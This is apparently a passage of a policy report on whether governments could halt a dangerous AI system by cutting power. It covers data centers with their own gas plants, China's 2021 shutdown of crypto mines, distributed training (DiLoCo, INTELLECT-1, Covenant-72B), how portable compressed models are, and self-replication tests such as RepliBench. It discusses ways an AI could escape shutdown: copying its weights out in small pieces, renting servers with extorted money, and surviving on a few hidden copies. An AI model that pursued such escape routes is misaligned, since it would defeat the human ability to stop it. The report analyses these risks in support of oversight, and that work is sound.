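Residents and a news organization noticed before the state did. Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine* reports that residents complained at a town meeting and said satellite images had shown some kind of unit on the site by February. In August, the news organization Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site. The footage in its article *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* shows at least 45 of the 62 generators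 running.

The state fined DataOne $1.07 million on 22 September. *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026) reports that the state let the generators run for another 45 days. The company could therefore operate for about 100 days after the inspectors saw them. DataOne said the generators were a temporary measure until its permanent fuel cells were ready. It disagreed with the state's decision but said it would apply for permits, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined more than $1 million* (2026).

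DataOne's engine supplier had announced a 400-megawatt order for the site in 2025, so anyone following the project knew that it would generate its own power. But the state had no current record of which machines were there and whether they were running. A New Jersey law of August 2026 requires data centers to report their electricity use every six months, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ high-density data center hit with $1 million fine*. Those reports might reveal a site that uses much more electricity than its utility delivers, but they would often be out of date because trailer-mounted generators can arrive and start running within weeks.

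The Vineland site also shows how a company can protect itself against losing its gas. DataOne plans to make 85 percent of the site's electricity from pipeline gas and wanted a tank of liquefied gas in case the pipeline failed, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*. The tank would hold 1.5 million gallons, equivalent to roughly 120 million cubic feet of gas, which could run all 62 generators at full output for four to five days. WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* reports that the city ordered DataOne to stop building the tank because it had begun without approval. The city council's planning rules may have unintentionally kept it possible to shut down the site by cutting off its gas.

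Gigawatt-scale plants are harder to hide, but outsiders can still struggle to tell who they supply. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how Cleanview's analysts traced a planned 7.5-gigawatt plant in Texas to Amazon by comparing air permits, construction permits and satellite images, then asked Amazon to confirm the link.

### How much planned capacity will have its own power

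A little more than a quarter of planned US data center capacity will have its own power plants, according to the best current estimate. In mid-2026 Thomas found 59 such projects, totaling about 90 gigawatts. An earlier edition, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 56 gigawatts and put the share at roughly 30 percent. The share fell because developers were announcing other data centers even faster than these.

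By October the total had passed 100 gigawatts, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026) reports that Global Energy Monitor, which tracks fossil fuel projects, counts 189 gigawatts of gas plants planned for US data centers, including many that may never be built.

Very little of this capacity is running yet. About 2 gigawatts were operating in mid-2026, three quarters of them at the two Colossus sites, and 60 percent of the total existed only as announcements or early plans. Operating capacity nearly doubled by October. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert 2026) reports a forecast from the data company Enverus that tries to allow for projects that fail. Enverus expects on-site generation to serve 22.5 gigawatts of new data centers from 2026 to 2030, about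 36 percent of all the capacity added. If Enverus is right, on-site power will be more common among the data centers that developers finish than among those they announce.

Many of these sites intend to connect to the grid later. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that their owners may keep the gas plants running even then because it pays to do so. Even an owner who switches to grid power can keep the turbines as backup in place of diesel generators. The utility could then cut off grid power by opening a breaker, but the turbines could run until somebody closed the gas valve, whereas diesel generators would run out of fuel after two days.

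On-site power also makes the utility's breaker less useful against training runs at a single site, which would otherwise be the easiest to stop by cutting power. Thomas finds that many of the largest sites with their own plants serve companies that train models.

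## China's 2021 order to cut power to cryptocurrency mines

In 2021 Chinese authorities ordered power companies to stop supplying cryptocurrency mines, and most of the country's mines shut down within weeks. This is a rare case of a state cutting off electricity to stop a whole class of computing.

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle. The first miner in the world to find an answer adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record and earns new coins. The puzzle's difficulty and the time of each answer are public, so anyone can estimate how many guesses per second the world's miners make in total.

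Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, accounted for about 1.1 percent of China's electricity demand in 2020, according to an estimate that Fortune (2021) cites.

### From Inner Mongolia to Sichuan

Regional governments issued the first orders, to save energy. In late February 2021 Inner Mongolia's Development and Reform Commission, the region's economic planning agency, published a draft plan to ban new cryptocurrency mines and close existing ones by the end of April. Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining's Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021) reports that the region had to meet central government targets, and that the same draft stopped approvals for new coke and steel projects. China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021) reports that the commission issued the final notice on 9 March with the region's industry department and energy bureau.

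Inner Mongolia was still looking for mines after the deadline. In May it set up a platform for the public to report illegal ones, and some miners had begun shipping their equipment abroad, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021).

That month a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, partly because of the financial risk to the public. The next orders gave mines much less time to close. Xinjiang's government told power plants in one industrial zone to close the mines there by 9 June. Those mines had been drawing 1.9 gigawatts, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021). Qinghai ordered all its mines to close the same day, and on 12 June Yunnan set a deadline of the end of the month.

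Miners had hoped that Sichuan would spare them, because its dams produce more electricity than it needs in the rainy season. But on Friday 18 June the province's planning commission and energy bureau ordered mining to stop by Sunday. *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*, by Ye and Feng, describes a copy of the notice that their newspaper verified. The notice ordered the Sichuan branch of State Grid, the state-owned utility, to close 26 companies suspected of mining. The commission would track their electricity use and report on it daily. Other power suppliers had to investigate their customers, immediately cut off any miners they found, and report by 25 June.

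The power went off in the early hours of Sunday, according to Huang's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). *China to shut down over 90% of its Bitcoin mining capacity* (Global Times, 2021) reports that several large groups of miners lost 20 to 40 percent of their computing capacity within 24 hours.

State Grid could act that weekend because it already had a list of 26 companies, which its own Sichuan branch had inspected and reported, according to the notice translated in CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown*. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* explains that these companies were also the easiest to find because they had registered with the government and set up in designated industrial zones. Smaller mines bought electricity privately from small power plants, not through State Grid, and the article predicts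 that the order would work less well against them. The miners who had cooperated with officials were therefore the first to lose power, which gave the others a reason to stay hidden.

### The national notice

China's National Development and Reform Commission and ten other national bodies signed a notice on 3 September and published it three weeks later. It banned new mines and required existing ones to close by a deadline. It also dealt with the gap in Sichuan by barring power producers, "especially small hydropower enterprises", from supplying mines through the grid or a private line, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021).

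Mines had to pay at least 0.3 yuan extra per kilowatt-hour until they closed. Sichuan set the surcharge at 2 yuan, which more than tripled the usual commercial price. Some local officials had once attracted mines with tax breaks and cheap power, but officials now had a reason to enforce the notice. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the central government would consider whether they had kept out new mines when assessing their record on saving energy.

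Later measures targeted miners who used someone else's electricity supply. In November 2021 the national commission said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and state-owned organizations, and would consider punitive prices for people mining on cheap household power (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) told the city's data center operators to check their sites for mining, including by customers, and to sign a pledge not to take part in it. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices. The landlord of a leased data center in Shanghai therefore has to know something about what its tenants compute, unlike the American landlord in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical.

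### How much computing stopped

The best public record of where mining took place comes from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance. The table shows its estimates of three countries' shares of all Bitcoin computing, from Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, and Cambridge Judge Business School (2022), *Bitcoin mining*.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
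|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | About 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share of global mining had been falling well before the orders, as mining grew faster elsewhere. It was effectively zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3 percent in September, the month of the national notice.

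Miners measure their worldwide computing power in exahashes per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Computing power fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June, a week after the Sichuan shutdown. By 21 December, just under six months later, it was back to 194, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. Bitcoin's rules helped the recovery, because the software makes the puzzle easier when answers come too slowly. Each machine still running therefore earned more coins after the Chinese ones went off, which gave people a stronger incentive to plug in new ones.

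A fall from about 194 to 57 is a drop of 70 percent, which is more than stopping China's mines would cause if China had only 46 percent of the world's mining. Part of the difference is chance, because an estimate for a single day depends on roughly a hundred answers and can easily be off by 10 percent. Chance can hardly explain all of it, so China's share in June was probably higher than Cambridge's April estimate, unless many mines elsewhere happened to stop at the same time.

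### Where the location data mislead

Most miners join a pool, a service that combines their guesses and divides the coins among them. Their machines connect to the pool over the internet, and each connection's internet address can be used to estimate which country it comes from. Cambridge collected these locations from up to four pools, which together covered 32 to 38 percent of the world's mining, and used them to estimate the rest. The estimates would be wrong if mining in the other pools was spread differently across countries.

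Miners can also hide their location by sending their traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay in a different country. Cambridge's figures regularly put about 3 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, although its researchers know of no significant mines in either country.

The same trick probably explains China's sudden return. The researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built enough secret sites in one month to go from nothing to 30 exahashes per second. They think many Chinese miners more likely kept running, used foreign relays during the summer, and switched to Chinese relays once they felt safer. A nearby relay is faster, which matters because a miner whose answer arrives late may lose the reward. The zero for July and August was therefore too low, and the figures for some other countries were too high.

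The worldwide total doesn't depend on internet addresses, so its collapse in June is much better evidence that a large part of China's mining actually stopped. The total cannot show how much of the later recovery took place in China.

Cambridge's figures used here end in January 2022, but the mining data company Luxor still publishes estimates. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in late 2025, with 14.1 percent of the world total, or about 145 exahashes per second. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) for the third quarter put China's share at 12.2 percent, or about 115 exahashes per second. China's 46 percent share before the ban would have been roughly 90. If these estimates are right, Chinese miners now do more computing than they did when mining was legal. They may use less electricity, because newer machines are far more efficient,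 so the ban could still count as a partial success for energy policy.

### The move to Kazakhstan and the United States

Many Chinese miners already knew how to move a mine because they did it every year. They ran their machines on Xinjiang's coal power in the dry season and took them to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. Rauchs reports that over the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 percent to 61 percent, while Xinjiang's fell from 55 percent to 10 percent.

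In 2021 some of the miners who left China went to Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang. Mining there peaked in October at 27 exahashes per second. The country then ran short of electricity, and repeated outages forced miners to stop. A week-long internet shutdown stopped them again in January 2022. Late that month, about seven months after the power cut in China, the national grid operator, KEGOC, cut off power to mines because of the shortage. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Cambridge's figure for January was still 25 exahashes per second, only 9 percent below the peak, so most of the miners from China evidently switched their machines back on whenever they could.

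A mine needs the internet to receive new transactions and claim its coins. A training run with all its data on site could continue through an internet shutdown, although an AI agent in the same building would lose contact with the outside world.

The United States gained more than Kazakhstan did. Its mining grew from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, and more than half of it was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since American mining had already risen by two thirds in the first half of the year. *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power*, published by In Bitcoin We Trust, similarly says of more recent figures that such estimates do not show machines moving between countries, because old machines may shut down in one place while new ones start up elsewhere.

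### How far the comparison with AI holds

Mines are much easier to black out than AI data centers. A miner who loses power for an hour loses only that hour's income, so few miners pay for generators that could carry the whole load. The computing therefore stopped when State Grid cut the power. A similar order against data centers like those in Northern Virginia would also have to cover their backup generators.

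AI companies would find it much harder to move than cryptocurrency miners. Each mining machine works on its own and exchanges very little data, so a miner can put a few hundred of them in a shed beside a remote dam. A large training cluster needs very fast links between its chips and elaborate cooling. The investment firm CoinShares estimates that a mining site costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt to build and an AI site $8 million to $15 million, according to Frances in *Bitcoin News Today*. An AI developer that lost its only large site could hardly build a replacement abroad in six months, and would struggle to hide one at home.

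However, mines are easier to recognize than data centers running a dangerous AI. Some mines in China called themselves data centers (one of the 26 companies in Sichuan had "Big Data" in its name), but most of their machines could do nothing except mine, so an inspector who went inside would know at once. The chips that run a dangerous AI model look the same as those running a harmless one, so officials who copied the Chinese approach would probably have to shut down every large AI site in an area. China was willing to do this to mining because it thought the industry contributed little to the economy, which few governments would say about AI.

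Chinese officials also had state-owned power companies that would carry out an order over a weekend, while American officials have no clear legal authority to issue such an order.

The comparison is least reassuring on speed of escape, because an AI model can copy itself elsewhere much faster than miners could move their machines. Miners had to load the machines onto trucks and ships, find a site with spare power and reinstall them, so worldwide mining took months to recover. An AI model can transfer over a network link in minutes and run on rented chips that are already switched on. Even the two days' notice in Sichuan would give it far more time than it needed, let alone the four months since Inner Mongolia's draft.

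The Chinese government could also tolerate some failure, because the country still saved electricity even if a tenth or a fifth of the mining carried on in secret. A government trying to stop one dangerous model would need to find every copy that could restart it. A copy small enough to run in a shed beside a dam would be about as hard to find as the secret mines China has been looking for since 2021.

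## AI training and serving spread over many sites

Cryptocurrency miners could leave China because each of their machines works alone, whereas developers train most large AI models on a few big campuses of closely linked chips. But since 2023, researchers have trained single models on computers in different cities and even different continents, using ordinary internet connections. A trained model is even easier to disperse, because one server may be enough to run it.

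### Why ordinary training needs one site

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers specifying how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. To save time, developers divide the batch among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. The groups must average their gradients before taking the next step to keep the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that the chips update one another several times a second. Because of this constant exchange, cutting power to some of the chips usually halts the whole run.

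A gradient contains one number for every weight, or parameter. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 160 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection, but only about a twentieth of a second over the fastest links between servers in a data center. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

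### The DiLoCo algorithm

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a training method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything with the others. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each group, called a worker, can be one server or a whole data center, and it holds a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data.

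In each round, every worker copies the shared weights and takes H ordinary training steps without contacting the others. It ends with slightly different weights from the ones it started with. The workers then average these differences:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_{i,t}\right)$$

The first θ stands for the shared weights at the start of round t, and the second for worker i's weights at the end of it. An outer optimizer, the rule for updating the shared weights, applies the average with momentum, which means that it also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds. Nesterov momentum, the kind that worked best in the experiments, usually takes this form:

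$$v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\Delta_t + \mu v_t\right)$$

Here v is the running total of past changes, μ is the share of that total that carries over, and η is the size of the update. Douillard and colleagues set μ to 0.9 and η to 0.7. If μ were 0 and η were 1, the new shared weights would be the average of the workers' weights. The workers copy the new shared weights and begin the next round.

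The differences contain as many numbers as a gradient, so each exchange takes as long as before. But the workers exchange only once every H steps, which reduces the total communication by about a factor of H. The table continues the 10-billion-parameter example, assuming that each step takes 23 seconds of computing and that the workers stop while they exchange data.

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Time spent computing | Time spent exchanging | Share of time computing |
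|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 160 seconds | 12% |
| 100 | 38 minutes | 160 seconds | 93% |
| 500 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 160 seconds | 99% |

Real exchanges take longer, because every worker has to receive data as well as send it.

With eight workers and 500 steps between exchanges, the model predicted text slightly better than one trained in the ordinary way with the same amount of computing and data. In another experiment, Douillard and colleagues randomly blocked workers from exchanges. Even when each worker had a 50 percent chance of missing any given exchange, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.1 percent. They also changed the number of workers during training and found that the result depended on the total amount of computing and little on when the workers supplied it. A power cut at some of the sites would therefore slow such a run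 without ruining the model.

These models had only 60 million to 400 million parameters, and adding more than eight workers brought little further benefit. Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight reduces model quality as much as cutting the computing by a third. It extrapolates that a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computing as a centralized one to produce an equally good model.

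### INTELLECT-1

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). At most 14 servers, with 112 GPUs in total, took part at once, in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia.

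The servers exchanged data only after every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes, and shrank each number to a single byte before sending it. Together these measures reduced the data sent by a factor of 400. The GPUs spent 96 percent of the time computing when all the servers were in the United States, and 83 percent when they were on three continents.

A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the whole run used about 140 kilowatts, not counting cooling. If eight data centers shared this load equally, each would have used less than 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a data center's electricity meter. The utilities presumably did not know they were powering parts of the same project.

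Servers could join or leave during training. Each one sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any server that sent none for six seconds. A new server copied the current weights from one already taking part, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The run started with 4 servers and grew to 14. On one occasion, 4 of the 12 servers then in use dropped out at the same time and training became unstable, so the team resumed from a checkpoint.

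Officials trying to stop INTELLECT-1 by cutting power would have had to black out every site. Each server held the whole model, so a single remaining server could have kept training, although it would have needed more than a year to do what 14 servers could do in six weeks. The organizers could also have recruited replacements. Shutting down the shared services would have been easier. The servers used a master database to keep track of one another and a commercial private network, Tailscale, to exchange data. Closing the Tailscale account would probably have interrupted the run everywhere at once, at least until the organizers found a substitute.

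### Larger runs over the open internet

Later projects have trained larger models and let strangers take part. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect took an existing 32-billion-parameter model and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 computers generated the attempts, using four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the weights. If those machines had lost power, the model would have stopped learning even if all the other computers had kept running.

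Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, and claimed in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that this was the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the pre-training of a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could join without permission, and the project rewarded contributors through a blockchain network called Bittensor. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, averaging about 17 per round. They computed for 20 minutes at a time, and each exchange of updates took only about 70 seconds because they compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146.

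The organizers deliberately kept more participants than they needed. On average 24 were submitting updates, and software called a validator chose up to 20 of the best. When someone dropped out, another participant could take over immediately. A power cut in one country would therefore have let people elsewhere step in and earn the reward, much as Bitcoin's rules encouraged new miners after China's shutdown.

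Covenant also depended on services the authorities could find. All participants stored their updates with Cloudflare and downloaded the chosen ones from there. Cloudflare could have blocked the accounts without cutting anyone's electricity, but the participants could have moved to another storage company within days or perhaps hours.

0G Labs (2026) disputes that Covenant was the largest run of its kind. The company says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over 1-gigabit connections, with technology it had developed with China Mobile. Its claim is based on the number of parameters, but a model can have many parameters and little training, and Lidin and colleagues claim the record for computing as well as size. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the part of Bittensor behind Covenant planned a much larger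 model next.

Models can also be trained on weaker machines. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, some of them in home gaming computers. Pluralis's methods split a model into pieces, so participants don't need enough memory to hold all of it. Stopping the training of a split model could take fewer power cuts than stopping INTELLECT-1's, because training halts if every machine holding any one piece loses power. The organizers can guard against this by giving each piece to many participants in different places.

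### The distance from the frontier

Developers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The table uses this rule for most of the runs, but the figure for Grok 4 is derived from a comparison by Epoch AI.

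| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Meta's own computers | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's own computers | Not public | Not public | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

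Covenant thus used about a thousandth as much computing as Grok 4, a model from the previous year. The difference in hardware is also large. According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3, 143 times as many as INTELLECT-1 had at its peak.

The gap has been closing. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up after about five and a half years, in 2031. But Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can assemble enough chips to keep up that pace. Based on what other networks have achieved, including Bitcoin and Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, it thinks today's training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. It concludes that they are unlikely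 to match the frontier this decade, mainly because they will lack computing power. It thinks the technical problems can be solved.

The most powerful models will therefore probably still come from large, visible sites for several years, and cutting power could interrupt their training. But a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be dangerous. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Covenant scored 67.1 percent and Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 65.6 percent. By that rough measure, people sharing computers over the internet matched a large company's model less than three years after its release. If a frontier model of 2026 were dangerous, a similar delay would give governments until about 2029 before an internet project could train something comparable. That date is uncertain, because one test is weak evidence and Consilience, which has more than half as many parameters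 as Covenant, did no better on it than random guessing.

### Companies that link their own campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from large companies that spread one training run over their own data centers. The companies have far more computing power and are easier to identify. They usually spread out a run because they can't get enough electricity at one site. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and few locations can supply that much to a single customer.

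Companies have already begun to spread out AI training. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. SemiAnalysis reports that Google could connect its sites in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train one model using several gigawatts of power. The Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed* reports that Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, also expects training to spread to more than one site but thinks the sites will have to be fairly close together.

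Sevilla and Troynikov's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published by Epoch AI, argues that distance is less of an obstacle. It describes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites near existing gas plants, from Illinois to Georgia, connected by 4,800 kilometers of private fiber-optic cable. The sites would exchange gradients after every step, as chips in one building do, rather than use DiLoCo. Each step would take about five seconds to compute, and the exchange would add less than a quarter of a second. The cable and its equipment would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

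In this design, a power cut at any one of the 23 sites would stop the whole run, because the others could not complete the next exchange. The company could soon resume without that site, since each site would hold a copy of the model and the other 22 would still have about 96 percent of the computing. To prevent a restart, officials would have to deal with many utilities and several state commissions, and disconnect the 10 gigawatts in stages to protect the grid. But one company would control all the sites, so a court order to it could stop them together.

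Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to build single campuses for as long as they can, because linked sites need more permits and more complicated software, and each long cable is another thing that can fail. They think companies will turn to linked sites for training runs above 10 gigawatts, and that each site will still use from several hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. Sites of that size would be easy to identify and disconnect, unlike the servers in a community project.

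With newer software, cutting power to any one site may no longer stop a training run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, which Google published in April 2026, describes a version of DiLoCo in which workers never wait for one another, as they do at the end of each round in the original. A central program, the synchronizer, collects updates from whichever workers are available and can continue with only one. A worker that has been off copies the current weights when it returns.

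A test of the method simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips with more than one chip failure a minute. With eight workers, the cluster spent 88 percent of its capacity on useful training, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can shrink to exclude failed chips. At least one worker was always running. The models actually trained had at most 9 billion parameters, so nobody has publicly shown that the method works for a frontier model.

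If a company put each of the eight workers on a separate campus, a utility that disconnected seven of them would leave the run going at about an eighth of its speed. If the utility instead disconnected the synchronizer, which everything passes through, the workers would go on training separately. The company could also start another synchronizer almost anywhere, because it runs on ordinary processors. The engineers wanted to protect training from broken chips, but the same design will also keep a run going through many deliberate shutdowns.

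### One trillion parameters on one server

Copies of a finished model run independently, and each can fit on a single server. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters then takes up about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the model and the conversations it is processing. Servers of this kind helped train INTELLECT-1, and each could run a model 100 times as large.

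The server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight average American homes or one home charger for an electric car. A utility could not identify it by its power use. Together, 7,500 of these servers would reach the 75-megawatt threshold in Texas, and 2,000 would reach the 20 megawatts at which NERC proposes to register computing sites. An office building could house one without a new grid connection, and a portable generator could power it during an outage.

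Compression also makes a model faster to move. Sending the 500 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit link would take less than seven minutes, a quarter of the time needed at two bytes per weight. An ordinary 1-gigabit connection would take a little over an hour. A group without a suitable server could split the model among several weaker machines, as Prime Intellect has done over the internet to generate training data.

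Cutting power can still stop a single copy if someone knows which building it is in, but finding that building is hard even when a known company is renting the server. For a popular commercial model, the best source would be the developer's records, which show where every authorized copy has been placed.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and nobody has a complete list of the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in 2025 with Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Cutting power to a developer's data centers would not stop copies running elsewhere. Officials could ask websites to remove the download, which would slow further spread but would not delete the copies people already had.

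Open-weight projects may also publish their checkpoints. Prime Intellect did so for INTELLECT-1, and the Covenant team released unfinished and final versions of its model under a license that permits almost any use. If officials had halted the Covenant run halfway, another group could have continued from a recent checkpoint, provided one was already public. Epoch AI expects internet training projects to lead to larger open-weight models and to limit how far governments can control AI by regulating large data centers.

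A model whose developer keeps the weights private is a better target, because the developer could in principle switch off every authorized copy. This advantage lasts only until someone steals the weights or the model copies them elsewhere.

### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

Tests published so far show that AI systems can do many of the steps in copying themselves, but the tests are weaker evidence that a system could do all of them in the real world undetected. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, each with about 70 billion parameters, had created working copies of themselves in 50 percent and 90 percent of trials. The models were given access to their own weights and a suitable computer, both of which an escaping commercial model would first have to obtain.

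The UK's AI Security Institute tested more of the process in *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. The tasks included obtaining money and computers, copying weights out of a protected system, starting a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models struggled with the identity checks that cloud companies use and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves but were improving quickly.

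Models have become much more capable since these tests, so the results are best read as a minimum. Colgan and colleagues at Brown already thought in October 2026 that some agents could move to almost any device. But an agent can break into another company's systems without moving its weights out of the developer's data center, and cutting power to that data center would then stop it. Before ordering a cut, officials would want to know whether the agent had also gained somewhere else to run its model. Records of large outgoing transfers would help, although a system might send the weights in small pieces over several weeks.

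### What a few small copies could do

Even if some copies survive, cutting power to the largest sites might remove most of the danger. A company that serves a popular model may use tens of thousands of servers. If officials shut down all but ten, the system would lose more than 99 percent of its capacity to write software, search for weaknesses or persuade people. It also could no longer train a strong successor, since a training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take a single eight-GPU server thousands of years. People would have more time to find the remaining copies and repair whatever the system had attacked.

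This argument is convincing when the danger comes from the amount of work a system can do. A plan to speed up AI research, for example, would need a lot of computing for experiments. The argument is much less convincing when one skilled agent can do serious harm. The agent in the Brown hypothetical runs on a few rented racks and still breaks into hundreds of organizations. One server can also run many agents at once by switching between them. If each server could run 100, 12 servers drawing about 120 kilowatts could run as many agents as took part in the OpenAI test of July 2026, although each agent might work more slowly.

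A small group of copies might also grow again by renting more servers. At 2025 prices of roughly 2 to 3 dollars an hour for each GPU, an eight-GPU server cost about 400 to 600 dollars a day, so an agent already extracting payments from victims could afford several. But each new rental would require an account, a payment and usually an identity check, and cloud companies could look for all three. Once the large sites were off, these companies' billing records would probably be more useful than utilities' meters for finding the remaining copies.

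## Machine learning in grid control rooms

Even when officials know which building a dangerous AI system is running in, a utility still has to open the right breakers. Nearly every step before that depends on software, and grid companies have begun adding machine learning to some of those steps. Most of these tools provide advice or help with paperwork, but at least one Chinese utility lets software send switching commands itself.

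### From the meter to the breaker

Suppose a utility has decided to disconnect a 300-megawatt data center. The operator in its control room may be a hundred miles away and sees the site only through measurements. Sensors in each substation record the voltage, the current and the position of every breaker, and a small computer in the substation sends the readings to the control room every few seconds.

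Readings contain errors, and some never arrive. A program called a state estimator therefore calculates the condition of the grid that best fits them all. It usually looks for the set of voltages x that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \frac{\left(z_i-h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here z is a meter's reading, h(x) is what the meter would show if the voltages were x and it had no error, and σ is the size of its usual error. Accurate meters have a smaller σ, so they count for more. If two equally good meters on the data center's line read 298 and 302 megawatts, the estimate is 300. If a third reads zero, the program normally discards that reading as faulty.

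Other programs compare the estimate with the limits of the equipment, simulate the loss of each important line and raise alarms. The operator checks that the grid can tolerate losing 300 megawatts, then selects the breaker on a screen and confirms the choice. The substation's computer energizes a coil, which releases a spring that pulls the breaker's contacts apart. The current stops within about a tenth of a second. A large site usually has several supply lines, so the operator has to repeat this for each one and then check that the flow has fallen to zero. If the order comes from a regional grid operator such as ERCOT, that operator's control room normally sends it to the utility's control room.

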